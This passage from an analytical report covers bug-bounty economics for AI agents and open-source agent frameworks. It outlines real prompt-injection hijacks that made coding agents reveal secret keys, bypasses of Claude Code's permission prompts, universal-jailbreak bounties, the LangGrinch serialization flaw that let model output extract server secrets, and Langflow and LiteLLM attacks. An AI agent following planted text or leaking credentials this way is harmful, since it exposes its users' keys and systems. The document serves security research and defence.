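Before starting a search, the researcher doesn't know which row the finding will end up in. Suppose there is a 10% chance that OpenAI will treat it as a critical security flaw, a 50% chance that it will accept it as a safety issue, and a 40% chance that it will exclude it. Then the most the researcher can expect for a valid hijack is

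$$0.1 \times \$30{,}000 + 0.5 \times \$7{,}500 + 0.4 \times \$0 = \$6{,}750$$

This is less than a quarter of the $30,000 that OpenAI advertises for critical flaws. A company can also raise the effective price by changing its rules. If OpenAI lowered the success threshold and half of the excluded hijacks then qualified for the safety reward, the expected figure would rise by $1,500. To get the same increase without changing the threshold, OpenAI would have to raise the safety reward from $7,500 to $10,500. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why researchers might be right to put scope ahead of reward.

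### What three real hijacks earned

Aonan Guan, a security researcher, hijacked three AI agents that work on code stored on GitHub. The agents came from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Guan planted text where each agent would read it and got the agent to reveal secret keys. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* covers the companies' response.

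Anthropic rated the flaw in its product 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid $100. GitHub first called its flaw a known issue that it could not reproduce, but eventually paid $500. The Next Web calls Google's payment undisclosed, while *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* gives it as $1,337, citing Guan's timeline. If that figure is right, the three payments total $1,937.

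At the $75 an hour used earlier, Anthropic's $100 payment covers 80 minutes of work. The amount matches the bounty Anthropic's program sets for reports that lead the company to describe a risk in its documentation. Anthropic responded to Guan's report by updating a page of security advice. The program's rules also treat flaws in this type of GitHub tool as non-core unless they affect a core product. These rules date from May 2026, six months after the payment, so Anthropic may have written some of them after it paid.

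A $100 payment is hard to defend for a flaw that Anthropic itself rated critical, although there is some case for a low payment. A severity score describes how bad an attack can be where it works, and GitHub's default settings reduce the number of victims by withholding secret keys from code that outsiders submit. Many projects that use AI agents override those settings, but not all do. A company that holds users responsible for setting up an agent safely may pay almost nothing, however severe the flaw.

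None of the three companies published an advisory or a CVE number, according to The Next Web, so people using older versions may not know they are at risk. Guan also got no official public record of the finding.

Three payments to one person are a poor guide to what hijacks usually earn. Google's AI event in Tokyo in April 2025 produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. That is roughly $5,700 per report, though not all the reports were about hijacks and participation was by invitation only.

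### Why companies exclude plain prompt injection

Most programs will not pay for a demonstration that planted text can change what a model writes. They exclude jailbreaks for similar reasons.

When OpenAI opened its first bounty program in 2023, it excluded model safety issues and asked researchers to report them through a separate form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's main reason, which was that these issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed." The 2026 safety program applies the same reasoning to unlisted problems, which it considers only if OpenAI could take a specific step to fix them.

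Google gives a more practical reason in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). It wants people to report bad model output through the product's feedback button because the button records the model version and what the user had been doing. Google's safety teams need both to work out what went wrong, and the fix is usually to train the whole model further rather than patch it.

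Cost is probably another reason, although the companies don't emphasise it. Gray Swan's earlier competition had a prize pool of $40,000 and produced 8,648 successful attacks. If a company had paid $7,500 for each one, it would have spent about $65 million. It could reject most of them as duplicates, but its staff would have to decide thousands of times whether an attack was a duplicate, which is difficult.

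Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user for permission before it runs commands, and researchers have found ways around this. Anthropic is working on a general fix. In the meantime, it accepts new reports but warns that it will probably close them as duplicates if the fix would cover them. This is reasonable, since Anthropic already knows about the problem, but it gives researchers little financial reason to look for more of these flaws, even though they are in the product itself.

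Critics reply that the damage is the same whether or not the flaw is easy to fix. The Next Web argues that someone who steals an access key with planted text can do as much with it as someone who stole it through a conventional coding error. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that a report can be useful even if the AI company has nothing to patch that day. For example, if a user worked out which new prompt injection hijacked their agent, the company could use this information to protect later models.

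The exclusion may also put off people who can fool a model but can't build a full attack. An attack like ReLeak needs both a text that fools the model and an open route for the data. Finding the route takes knowledge of software, but fooling the model may not. The best performer in Gray Swan's original arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at tricking models, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Most of the standing programs pay someone like this nothing for a new way to fool a model unless they can also show what damage it does. If nobody reports the trick, the company learns about it only when someone else combines it with an open route.

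The companies are right that paying for every successful text would waste money, but that isn't a good reason not to pay for a new technique that works in many situations. They already pay for such techniques in other areas. In 2025 Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting past a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden questions. Like a prompt injection, a universal jailbreak isn't a discrete bug. Anthropic limited its costs by inviting applications, testing one defence and paying only for methods that worked broadly. A company could set similar terms for planted text, such as paying for a technique that hijacks an agent in most of a fixed set of tasks.

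### Prize contests

AI companies do pay for plain prompt injection in contests. Gray Swan opened its largest contest on October 20, 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection, and planned to release new scenarios every week until November 2. Anthropic and Google are helping to pay for attacks that would often earn nothing in their standing bounty programs.

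A contest solves the cost problem because the sponsors fix the total in advance. If contestants find twice as many successful texts, each success earns less. Researchers benefit too, because Gray Swan provides the simulated environments and they don't need to buy accounts or fill a mailbox with realistic messages. They also know beforehand what counts as a success, which leaves less to argue about afterwards. The sponsors pay out the prizes even if nobody finds anything new, whereas a company with a standing program pays a researcher nothing for a month without findings.

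The average payment is still small. If the October contest attracted 464 people, as the earlier one did, its prizes would average about $650 per person, up from $86. The best contestants get much more, so the prizes may be worth a professional's time only if they expect to finish near the top.

Contests have two other weaknesses. They last only a few weeks, so contestants don't test a model or feature released afterwards until the next contest. Their simulated environments are good for testing models but less useful for finding product flaws. A contestant who attacks a simulated mailbox can't discover that Microsoft's real servers will fetch an image from an attacker's address. A contest is therefore a poor substitute for a standing program that covers the product itself.

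Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill than writing the kind of clever prompt that once fooled a chatbot. The arena's community grew to about 15,000 people, counted by membership of its online chat channel, and Fredrikson said it would have shrunk without a lot of effort from the company. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates, and it invites the best contestants to take part in paid testing for its clients. Because it sells this testing, Gray Swan benefits from the idea that skilled testers are rare. But Fredrikson also said that an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience, which suggests that companies could enlarge the pool by paying people to learn.

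Google's live hacking events, called bugSWAT, combine a contest with a bounty program. They are short and invitation-only, but Google pays for each flaw found in real products. At the event for its cloud products, 130 reports earned $1.6 million, or about $12,300 each. The Tokyo event two months earlier paid less than half as much per report. The difference could mean that Google values AI flaws less, or that the researchers in Tokyo found less serious ones.

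### What the published totals show about effort

Google paid 747 researchers $17.1 million in bounties in 2025, up from $11.8 million for 660 researchers in 2024, according to the German news site heise online. The average per researcher rose by 28%, to about $22,900. Microsoft paid a record $20 million in bounties, according to The Next Web's 2026 report *AI is flooding bug bounties*. These totals cover all of both companies' products, and hijacking flaws probably account for a small part of them.

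Payments for AI flaws are much lower. BestHub's *Google’s 15‑Year Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $81.6 Million, 2025 Rewards Jump 40%* puts Google's 2025 payments for them at $890,000, or about 5% of the total, compared with $3.7 million for Chrome. BestHub is not a strong source, and its figure is hard to reconcile with Google's own. In October 2025, Kotsovinos and Flynn wrote that Google had so far paid over $430,000 for AI issues, but the Tokyo event alone had paid over $400,000 that spring. Either almost all the money had gone to a few invited researchers, or the $430,000 excluded the events. In that case, the two amounts add up to over $830,000, which is close to BestHub's figure, although some of the $430,000 dates from before 2025.

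If Google paid roughly $890,000, that would cover about 11,900 hours of work at $75 an hour, or about six people working full time for a year across all of its AI products. The actual hours could be several times higher, because most searches fail and many researchers work for less than $75 an hour or for the experience. They could also be lower if a few skilled people found valuable flaws quickly.

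A change in the total is even harder to interpret. Payments rise when a company raises its rewards, as Google did in 2024, even if researchers find no more flaws than before, and when a company releases products with more flaws. They fall when products become safer, but also when researchers give up. A total for AI flaws also includes problems other than hijacking, such as model theft, so readers can't tell from it how many people were looking for hijacks.

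Bounty totals also leave out the searching that companies do themselves or buy elsewhere. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would join its teams in using its models to test its defences. Google has built automated systems that create malicious web pages to attack Chrome's agent, and Gray Swan runs private arenas for AI developers. A company could therefore pay small bounties and still search its products thoroughly. The number of attempts is a better measure of effort than the amount paid, because it includes the failures. Gray Swan's earlier contest had roughly 31 attempts for every success.

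## What one flaw in a shared agent framework is worth, and what its finder is paid

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic pay researchers who report flaws in products they sell. Many agents also depend on free frameworks, whose maintainers earn little or nothing from most users. One flaw in a popular framework can expose thousands of agents, so it may be worth far more to an attacker than a researcher would earn by reporting it.

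### The attacker's profit

A criminal who attacks a framework builds the attack once and can then use it on every vulnerable copy. Let $N$ be the number of deployments, meaning running applications that contain the framework. Let $s$ be the share of them that the attacker can still reach and exploit, $g$ the average gain per victim, and $F$ the cost of building the attack. (In the calculation of a broker's offer, $g$ meant something else.) The attack is worth

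$$V = N s g - F$$

A hypothetical framework has 100,000 deployments. An attacker who can exploit 1% of them and gains $50 from each takes $50,000 from 1,000 victims. If building the attack costs $20,000, the profit is $30,000.

Now suppose the same applications are spread evenly over five unrelated frameworks. Each framework has 20,000 deployments and 200 possible victims, so a flaw in one of them brings in $10,000. The attack still costs $20,000 to build, so the attacker would lose $10,000. With these numbers, a framework becomes worth attacking at 40,000 deployments.

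This protection disappears when attacks become cheap. If $F$ falls to $5,000, a flaw in any of the five smaller frameworks earns the attacker $5,000. Attacks have already become cheaper for one real framework, Langflow, which lets people build agents by connecting blocks on a screen. *Metasploit Ships Six Exploit Modules for Langflow* (Ferris, 2026) reported in October that the security company Rapid7 had added six Langflow attacks to Metasploit, a free toolkit that security testers and criminals use. Five of the six exploit critical flaws. An attacker who uses one of these modules pays almost nothing to build the attack, but it works only on copies of Langflow that nobody has updated.

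The gain per victim also varies widely around the average. Most victims may have nothing worth stealing, while one has the keys to a large company's cloud account. The formula describes criminals who attack everyone they can reach, whereas a spy who wants a particular company's data cares very little about $N$.

### The monoculture debate

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Bace and colleagues (2003) made the best-known case against depending on one piece of software. Microsoft Windows then ran on the great majority of desktop computers, and they compared this to a monoculture in farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop because all the plants are alike. An attack that works on one Windows computer works on most others, so it can spread faster than people can respond. They suggested that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

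The argument also applies to agent frameworks, except that an attack doesn't have to spread between machines. Attackers can scan the internet for vulnerable copies and attack each one directly. *LangDrained* (Tokarev, 2026) compares a flaw in LangChain with a 2021 flaw in Log4j, a free component for recording what a program does. The Log4j flaw affected an estimated 93% of companies' cloud environments. Many companies didn't know they were using Log4j, because it came with other software. Tokarev writes that companies can also end up using LangChain without noticing, as part of another library.

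Critics of the monoculture argument reply that popular software gets more scrutiny. If 50 researchers are willing to examine agent frameworks, all 50 can work on a single one, but five frameworks would get ten each. One fix also serves everybody. Using two frameworks costs a company more money, since it has to train its staff on both and keep both up to date. It may even make the company less safe, because an attacker can get in through a flaw in either one.

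Software that seems diverse can still have similar flaws. LangChain has separate versions for Python and JavaScript, and in December 2025 both turned out to have closely related flaws. Frameworks that look unrelated may also rely on the same component.

Separating expected loss from the risk of many simultaneous losses resolves part of the disagreement. Suppose each framework, whatever its size, has a 10% chance per year of a flaw that attackers exploit against everyone they can reach.

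| | One framework | Five unrelated frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected victims per year | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of at least one attack in a year | 10% | 41% |
| Chance that all 1,000 possible victims are hit in the same year | 10% | 0.001% |

The expected number of victims is the same with one framework as with five. With one, nothing happens in most years and occasionally everyone is hit. With five, attacks are on average five times as common, but each has only a fifth as many victims. A company that only wants to keep its own data safe has no reason to prefer either. An insurer has reason to prefer five, because 1,000 claims in one week could ruin it, and so does a government whose agencies would all need the same few specialists to clean up.

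So the monoculture argument is strongest where losses do more damage when they happen at the same time, or where, as in the first example, smaller frameworks aren't worth attacking. Elsewhere the critics have a good case. Concentration also makes a bounty more effective, because a dollar spent searching the single framework protects five times as many deployments as a dollar spent searching one of the five smaller ones. On this reasoning, flaws in popular frameworks should earn some of the highest rewards in agent security.

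### LangGrinch

The best-documented test is a LangChain flaw, CVE-2025-68664, also known as LangGrinch. Cyata (2025), the security company that found it, describes how it worked.

LangChain regularly saves structured data, such as messages and log entries, and loads it again later. It puts a reserved marker on its own objects so that it can identify and rebuild them. But when ordinary data contained the same marker, LangChain saved it unchanged. An attacker could plant text that led the AI model to include the marker in its output. LangChain would save this output during normal logging, load it again, and treat it as a trusted object.

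The mistake mattered because LangChain could, by default, fill in such an object with secrets from the server's settings, such as passwords and access keys. One of the object types that LangChain trusted also contacted an outside server as soon as LangChain rebuilt it, so an attacker could use it to collect a secret without seeing the agent's replies. Cyata suspected that the flaw could also let an attacker run code, but found no direct way to do it.

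LangGrinch is a flaw in a framework rather than in a model. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), a public record, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

The error had been in LangChain's core for two and a half years. Cyata's researcher noticed that others had closely examined LangChain's tools and its connections to other services but had found very little in the core. This weakens the argument that popularity brings scrutiny, or at least shows that the scrutiny can be uneven. The error was also hard to spot because it was a missing check. The researcher was studying how LangChain loads data, but the check was missing from the code that saves it.

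Cyata reported the flaw on December 4, 2025, through huntr, a bounty platform for AI software. LangChain's maintainers replied the next day and published a fix and an advisory on December 24. That took 20 days, much faster than the 87 to 109 days Microsoft needed for the slowest ReLeak fix. The maintainers also changed the defaults that had made the flaw dangerous.

LangChain paid $4,000. According to Cyata, huntr said this would be the most the project had ever awarded, and that earlier bounties had not exceeded $125. Of 50 LangChain reports from 2024 and 2025 in huntr's own listing, nine earned a total of $915. Seven earned $125 each and two earned $20 each. One of the $125 awards was for a flaw that let planted text tamper with a database. Most of the unpaid reports were classified as duplicates, spam, or information that required no fix.

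A $4,000 reward is much larger than $125, but it is small for the work it has to pay for. In the earlier example of a bounty search, the researcher could expect to receive 14.7% of an advertised reward. At that rate, a $4,000 reward has an expected value of $588 before the search starts, which pays for just under eight hours at $75 an hour. The LangChain researcher wrote that finding something meaningful there took "quite a while".

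For an attacker with the invented costs and gains used above, 480 victims would have been enough to make $4,000 in profit.

Cyata had another reason to look for flaws, because it sells software for monitoring and controlling companies' AI agents and used its description of LangGrinch to advertise that software. If the publicity brought in one customer worth $20,000, it earned Cyata five times the bounty. Tokarev's employer, Cyera, also sells security products. It says it discovered LangGrinch and two other LangChain flaws, one that exposed files on a server and one that exposed stored conversations.

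Publicity therefore rewards some of the searching that bounties don't, but it directs the effort towards well-known software. A flaw in LangChain makes headlines, but few potential customers will have heard of an obscure component that LangChain depends on, even though a flaw there may do as much damage.

### Downloads are not deployments

Nearly every account of LangGrinch mentions that developers had downloaded LangChain about 847 million times, but this number doesn't measure $N$.

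Many companies have automated systems that rebuild and test their software whenever a programmer changes it. Each rebuild can download LangChain again, so one application may account for thousands of downloads. The total also includes old versions that nobody runs any more. But it can also undercount applications, since a company can download LangChain once, keep a copy on its own servers, and install it in many applications.

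Recent downloads are only slightly more useful. Cyata cites about 98 million in one month, or roughly 3.3 million a day. That implies about 3.3 million deployments if the average deployment downloads LangChain once a day, but only about 33,000 if it does so 100 times a day. With the earlier values for $s$, $g$ and $F$, an attack would earn about $1.6 million in the first case and lose $3,500 in the second.

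The share of applications that an attacker can exploit is just as uncertain. LangGrinch affected only applications that used one of 12 features, and the attacker also had to get text to the model and make it produce the output the exploit needed. Cyata describes the 12 features as very common, which is plausible, but that doesn't show how many applications used them with text from strangers.

GitHub stars, another popular measure, are worse. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) infers from Langflow's 145,000 stars that many copies are exposed to the internet. A star is a bookmark, and people can leave one without installing the software. Surveys of real systems are better evidence. Tokarev cites the security company Wiz's finding that LiteLLM, which connects applications to AI models, is in 36% of cloud environments. That figure still doesn't show how many of those copies an attacker can reach.

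A fair bounty is hard to set because a maintainer can't easily estimate how much harm a fix prevents, and a researcher who asks for more money can't prove it either.

### What frameworks pay now

Until early 2026, LangChain offered "ad hoc" bounties for flaws in its main packages. It then published a fixed scale with a maximum of $4,000 for an open-source flaw, the same as the LangGrinch award. On July 30, 2026, LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* replaced the scale with links to two disclosure programs on the platform Intigriti.

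Grafana Labs, which makes open-source software for monitoring computer systems, also used Intigriti. It used a calculator from Intigriti to set its rewards above the industry median (Grafana Labs, 2024).

| Program | High-severity flaw | Critical flaw |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain open source, early 2026 | $500–2,000 | $2,000–4,000 |
| LangSmith, LangChain's commercial platform, early 2026 | $1,000 or more | $5,000–10,000 or more |
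| LangChain, both programs, since July 30, 2026 | No promised reward | No promised reward |
| Grafana Labs, 2024 | $2,000–7,500 | $7,500–10,000, or up to $15,000 for severity 9.5 and above |

By Grafana Labs' scale, a flaw with LangGrinch's severity would have earned at least $7,500.

Under its two bounty scales, LangChain could pay less for a flaw that affected thousands of other companies than for one that affected LangChain alone. It offered at most $4,000 for a critical open-source flaw, which it defined as one that gives reliable access to sensitive data, or lets an attacker run code, "across many deployments". It offered $5,000 or more for a flaw that exposed its own customers' data or its internal systems.

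It is unclear whether LangChain still pays for reports to its open-source program on Intigriti. LangChain describes the program as one "without bounties", but its *Security policy* calls both of its disclosure programs "bug bounty" programs. The Intigriti page also showed total payouts of $13,250 in early December 2026, with an average of $631, which implies 21 payments. LangChain may have made them before it stopped offering bounties, or it may still reward some reports, since its rules leave rewards to its discretion.

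Researchers can't plan on being paid for a report. LangChain had accepted 25 of the 190 reports it received (13%), and its payouts averaged about $70 per report submitted, less than an hour's pay at $75. Skilled researchers surely do better, because many of the rejected reports were probably careless or generated by AI tools. Still, with an average this low, someone who depends on bounties would look elsewhere.

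LangChain's program for its commercial products had received only 19 reports by mid-November. LangChain had accepted five of them, and the program's page showed no payouts. Cost may explain why researchers send ten times as many reports about the open-source code. Anyone can download and search that code for free, but LangChain gives researchers no free access to the paid plans of its commercial platform.

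The new terms may also reduce what finders gain from publicity. When Cyata reported LangGrinch, huntr was due to publish the details automatically after a few months. Under the Intigriti rules, researchers need LangChain's written consent to discuss a flaw. LangChain still publishes advisories, so the flaw need not stay secret, but a security company that looks for flaws to gain publicity can't count on getting it, and LangChain doesn't promise to pay instead.

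Both sets of LangChain's rules exclude prompt injection on its own. The current program accepts planted text only as a way to exploit a flaw in the framework's code, so LangGrinch would still qualify. This boundary is sensible because LangChain can fix a missing check but can't train the AI models its users choose.

Researchers often earn nothing for finding flaws in connectors, the code that links an agent to a service such as a database or a notes app. Many of LangChain's connectors are in langchain-community, a package that volunteers maintain. LangChain accepted reports about this package but offered no bounties for them under the early 2026 scale or the previous policy. huntr lists a high-severity flaw in the package, CVE-2025-2828, without a payment, and its LangChain page now shows a $0 reward at every severity level. Google's bounty program for open-source software, which might have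 been an alternative for some researchers, is paused.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, makes the same problem more common. A developer can publish an MCP connector for anyone to use, but may have no income from it and no budget for rewards. Shared frameworks also concentrate the risk. People use Langflow to build MCP connectors, and agents can reach connectors through LiteLLM's gateway, so a flaw in either framework can expose many connected tools at once.

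### Langflow and the race after disclosure

A fix to a framework, unlike Microsoft's fixes to Copilot, protects only the people who install it. Attackers can also learn from the announcement of the fix where to look for the flaw.

On March 17, 2026, Langflow's maintainers published an advisory about a flaw that let anyone on the internet run code on an exposed copy without a password. Sysdig set up decoy copies within hours and recorded the first attack about 20 hours after the advisory. After 25 hours, an attacker was collecting passwords and access keys from a decoy. Nobody had published a working exploit, but the advisory contained enough detail for attackers to write their own.

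The first attacker took at most 20 hours and may have been faster, because Sysdig's decoys would have missed earlier attacks on real copies elsewhere. The number of attackers is less certain, because Sysdig saw six internet addresses in 48 hours, and several probably belonged to the same people.

Companies take a median of about 20 days to install a fix, according to Sysdig. If the fix is ready when the advisory appears and companies install it at a steady rate, about 97% of copies are still vulnerable 20 hours later. In the example at the start, the attacker would still have about 970 of the 1,000 possible victims. The report has therefore hardly reduced $s$, but it has reduced $F$ because the advisory explains the flaw.

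This lowers the value of each report until users update, but it is not a reason for researchers to keep framework flaws to themselves, since an attacker who found this one first could have used it unnoticed for months. Maintainers can give users more time to update by withholding technical details for a while after releasing a fix. Cyata did something similar with LangGrinch when it declined to publish a ready-made exploit.

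Attackers do not always react so quickly. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) describes another Langflow flaw, which let an attacker read the key that protects users' logins. The advisory came out on March 20 and included a one-line demonstration. CrowdSec, which collects reports of attacks from its users' machines, first recorded an attempt to exploit the flaw on August 19, five weeks after someone added a check for it to a popular scanning tool. By the end of August, it had recorded attempts from 275 IP addresses.

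CrowdSec concludes that the advisory came out five months before attackers began trying to exploit the flaw. The evidence for this is thin, because CrowdSec's detection rule went live only on August 3 and could not have recognised earlier attempts. The rule then detected no attempts for 16 days, which is better evidence of a delay. CrowdSec also counts only attempts, and does not know whether any succeeded.

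Attackers have continued to target Langflow. By late August, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed six other Langflow flaws as exploited. In July, IBM (2026), which makes Langflow, announced that the feature attacked in March was vulnerable again because a list of blocked components was incomplete. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported attacks on another flaw on September 1.

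In late October, IBM disclosed two more flaws in Langflow that attackers could exploit without an account, both with a severity of 9.8. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, they affected every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. A third flaw in the same bulletin is closer to agent hijacking, because someone with a low-level account could get Langflow's built-in AI assistant to write and submit code containing commands for the server.

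### LiteLLM and losses outside the code

Concentration can be dangerous even if researchers find every coding error. LiteLLM, for example, often stores a company's access keys for many AI models, so an attacker who gets into one LiteLLM server can steal all the keys stored there. This makes $g$ large as well as $N$.

In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP published a version of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys. Tokarev traces the attack to the security scanner Trivy. Trivy's maintainers had misconfigured their automated build system, which let an attacker steal credentials from it. TeamPCP used some of them to release a malicious version of Trivy, which stole more credentials from the projects that ran it. These let the group publish under LiteLLM's name. By August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that more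 than 2,500 organisations might have had credentials exposed. Gerke, in *TeamPCP*, puts the number at almost 2,500.

LiteLLM's maintainers rebuilt their release process after the attack, but a second attack followed on October 21. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces it to a master key that had been in a public code repository since May. The key led to the theft of three GitHub access tokens, which let their holder act as a LiteLLM developer. Arghire (2026) explains in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that the attacker used stolen tokens to submit and approve the malicious packages. The new release process then published the packages as an official version.

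Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* that the hidden program used a feature that runs code whenever Python starts. The malicious version was available for less than three hours, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. It put at risk developers whose systems automatically installed the latest version, but not those who had specified an older one.

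Quick updates reduce $s$ when the danger is an old coding error like LangGrinch, but increase it when the danger is a malicious new release. A company can wait a day or two before installing ordinary updates, but that would have been too long for Langflow's March flaw.

A bounty for errors in LiteLLM's code would not have prevented either attack, because the first began in another project and the second with a leaked key. A program with a wider scope might have helped in October, since the key was public for about five months and anyone who noticed it could have reported it. LangChain's disclosure program asks for reports of leaked credentials and of ways to tamper with its releases. Triage staff also need to treat such reports fairly. They dismissed GitGuardian's reports of leaked private keys without payment, which could discourage others from sending similar ones.

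Concentration also affects companies that run AI models for others. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, mention a November breach at one such company, Fireworks, that affected Cursor, Notion and Uber. The breach did not require a flaw in those three companies' own software, so researchers in their bounty programs may have had nothing to find.

### Why maintainers capture so little of the value

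A victim usually loses more than the attacker gains, since it has to replace its keys, investigate the attack and perhaps compensate its own customers. If each of the invented framework's 1,000 possible victims would lose $1,000 in an attack, and an unreported flaw has a 10% chance of leading to one, finding and fixing the flaw saves users an average of $100,000.

The maintainers get only a small part of this benefit. They give the framework away, and most open-source licences disclaim responsibility for damage. An attack could still hurt their reputation or the sales of a related product. If those losses equal 2% of what users lose, a fix is worth $2,000 to the maintainers. A $4,000 bounty would then be twice what the fix is worth to them, but only 4% of what it is worth to everyone.

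The benefit averages $1 for each of the 100,000 deployments. No ordinary user would set up a bounty program for that, and each would get the fix free if somebody else paid. Economists call this kind of thing a public good, because everyone can use it whether or not they have paid for it, and people tend to spend too little on such goods. But a company with 5% of the deployments would save $5,000 on average, so it could pay the whole $4,000 itself and still gain. Large users therefore have a selfish reason to fund rewards, if they know they depend on the framework. Several smaller users could do the same by pooling their money.

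Maintainers also bear costs that users don't, because someone has to read every report, including the bad ones. If reviewing each of the 165 reports that LangChain had not accepted took an hour at $75, the total would have been about $12,400, nearly as much as the $13,250 in payouts. Intigriti checks reports first, which should reduce the burden on LangChain, but the work still costs money.

Fixes can also annoy users. The LangGrinch patch made three changes to how LangChain loads saved data, any of which could break existing applications. Users would notice a broken application immediately but would probably never know if the patch had saved them from an attack.

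Maintainers who sell something alongside a free framework have more reason to pay. LangChain sells LangSmith, and a serious flaw in its open-source code could make customers doubt that product. This may be why LangChain paid anything for LangGrinch. But the incentive depends on how much the maintainers sell, which may be unrelated to how many people a flaw would harm. A volunteer with nothing to sell doesn't have this incentive, even if thousands of agents use their connector.

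A bug bounty program that sets rewards by severity score alone pays a researcher the same for a critical flaw in a framework with 100 deployments as for one in a framework with 100,000. 0DIN partly avoids this problem by considering how many products share a weakness.

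## Whether fixing one flaw leaves attackers with fewer

When a company buys a bug report and fixes the flaw, its users gain only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used it. They gain little if the attacker can switch to another flaw that serves the same purpose. Researchers debated both conditions long before AI agents existed.

### Rescorla's case against looking for flaws

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla questioned whether the effort spent finding flaws does any measurable good. The argument starts with someone who has just found a flaw and can either report it or keep quiet. Reporting it leads to a fix and an announcement, which shows attackers how to attack everyone who has not yet installed the fix. Keeping quiet does no harm unless an attacker finds the flaw independently. In that case, the attacker uses it in secret for a while, and the public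 attacks follow anyway once somebody notices.

Let $C_{pub}$ be the harm from attacks after the announcement, $C_{priv}$ the harm from secret attacks before it, and $p_r$ the chance of rediscovery. Rescorla assumes that every rediscoverer is an attacker, which favours reporting. Even so, a report reduces the expected harm only if

$$p_r\,(C_{priv}+C_{pub}) > C_{pub}$$

The chance of rediscovery has to be above 50% if secret attacks do as much harm as public ones, but only above 10% if they do nine times as much.

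Rescorla estimated $p_r$ from the supply of flaws. If a program has 1,000 flaws and people find 50 of them during its lifetime, the chance that anyone finds a particular flaw is about 5%. A program that is running out of flaws should also yield fewer each year. Rescorla looked for such a decline in four operating systems, using a US government index of published flaws that listed 111 for Windows NT 4.0. None of the four showed a clear downward trend. Rescorla also traced 1,391 flaws to the releases that introduced them and grouped them by year of introduction. Among the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a convincing decline.

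A steady rate of discovery suggests that there are too many flaws for researchers to noticeably reduce the supply, but the index Rescorla used gave only approximate dates and did not record how many people were searching. If twice as many people search while flaws become twice as hard to find, the rate stays the same even though the supply is shrinking. Rescorla also assumed that people find flaws in random order. If they tend to look in the same places, two people are more likely to find the same flaw than the size of the supply suggests.

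### How often two people find the same flaw

A year later, Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* looked for actual cases of rediscovery. Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 credited outside finders for 182 flaws. Ozment used published reports and emails from the finders to check which of them had worked independently, and counted 14 flaws (7.7%) with two or three separate finders. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be from about 5% to 12%. The count is also probably too low, since Microsoft did not necessarily credit every finder and people have little reason to report a flaw that has already been patched.

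Ozment also tested whether flaws run out, using the operating system OpenBSD, whose public code history shows when each error entered the code. People found 39 flaws in version 2.2 over 30 months. Two of the ten statistical models Ozment tried fitted the data, and they gave estimates of only about four and 11 remaining flaws. Models that assume no depletion might also have fitted. When Ozment and a colleague repeated the analysis with more data, they found that depletion began later and was slower, although the rate of reports still fell over time.

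In 2017 two larger studies reached very different figures. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of the research organisation RAND, examined 207 exploits from a private group, dating from 2002 to 2016, an unusual source that Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* discusses. They checked how many of the underlying flaws had since become public. According to CyberScoop, others had found 0.87% of a given stockpile after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. On average, a flaw lasted 6.9 years before it became public.

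RAND could hardly count rediscoveries that stayed secret, and attackers have every reason to hide theirs. The think tank BASIC considers RAND's 5.7% rediscovery rate too low because it leaves out other groups working on the same software. BASIC also objects that some of the dates came from people's memories. The security company Flashpoint says RAND probably didn't know when most of the second finders made their discoveries.

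Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted duplicate reports instead. They examined 2,679 flaws, almost all of high or critical severity, and found that 12.7% had more than one independent finder. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was 3.5% for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but that figure comes from only two duplicates among 57 flaws. CyberScoop reported at the time that the first version of the study gave a rate of 15–20% a year. The researchers lowered their estimates after discovering that Google's automatic testing system had generated some Chrome duplicates by reporting the same flaw twice.

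Their method also misses rediscoveries. Two groups found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

The last column of the table gives the result of Rescorla's inequality for each rate. It shows how many times more harm secret attacks must do than public ones before a report reduces total harm.

| Study | Flaws examined | Found again | Harm ratio needed |
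|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 in Microsoft products | 7.7% before the patch | 12 |
| Ablon and Bogart | 207 behind private exploits | 5.7% in a year | 17 |
| Ablon and Bogart | The same | 40% in 14 years | 1.5 |
| Herr and colleagues | 2,679 in four products | 12.7%, mostly before the patch | 7 |

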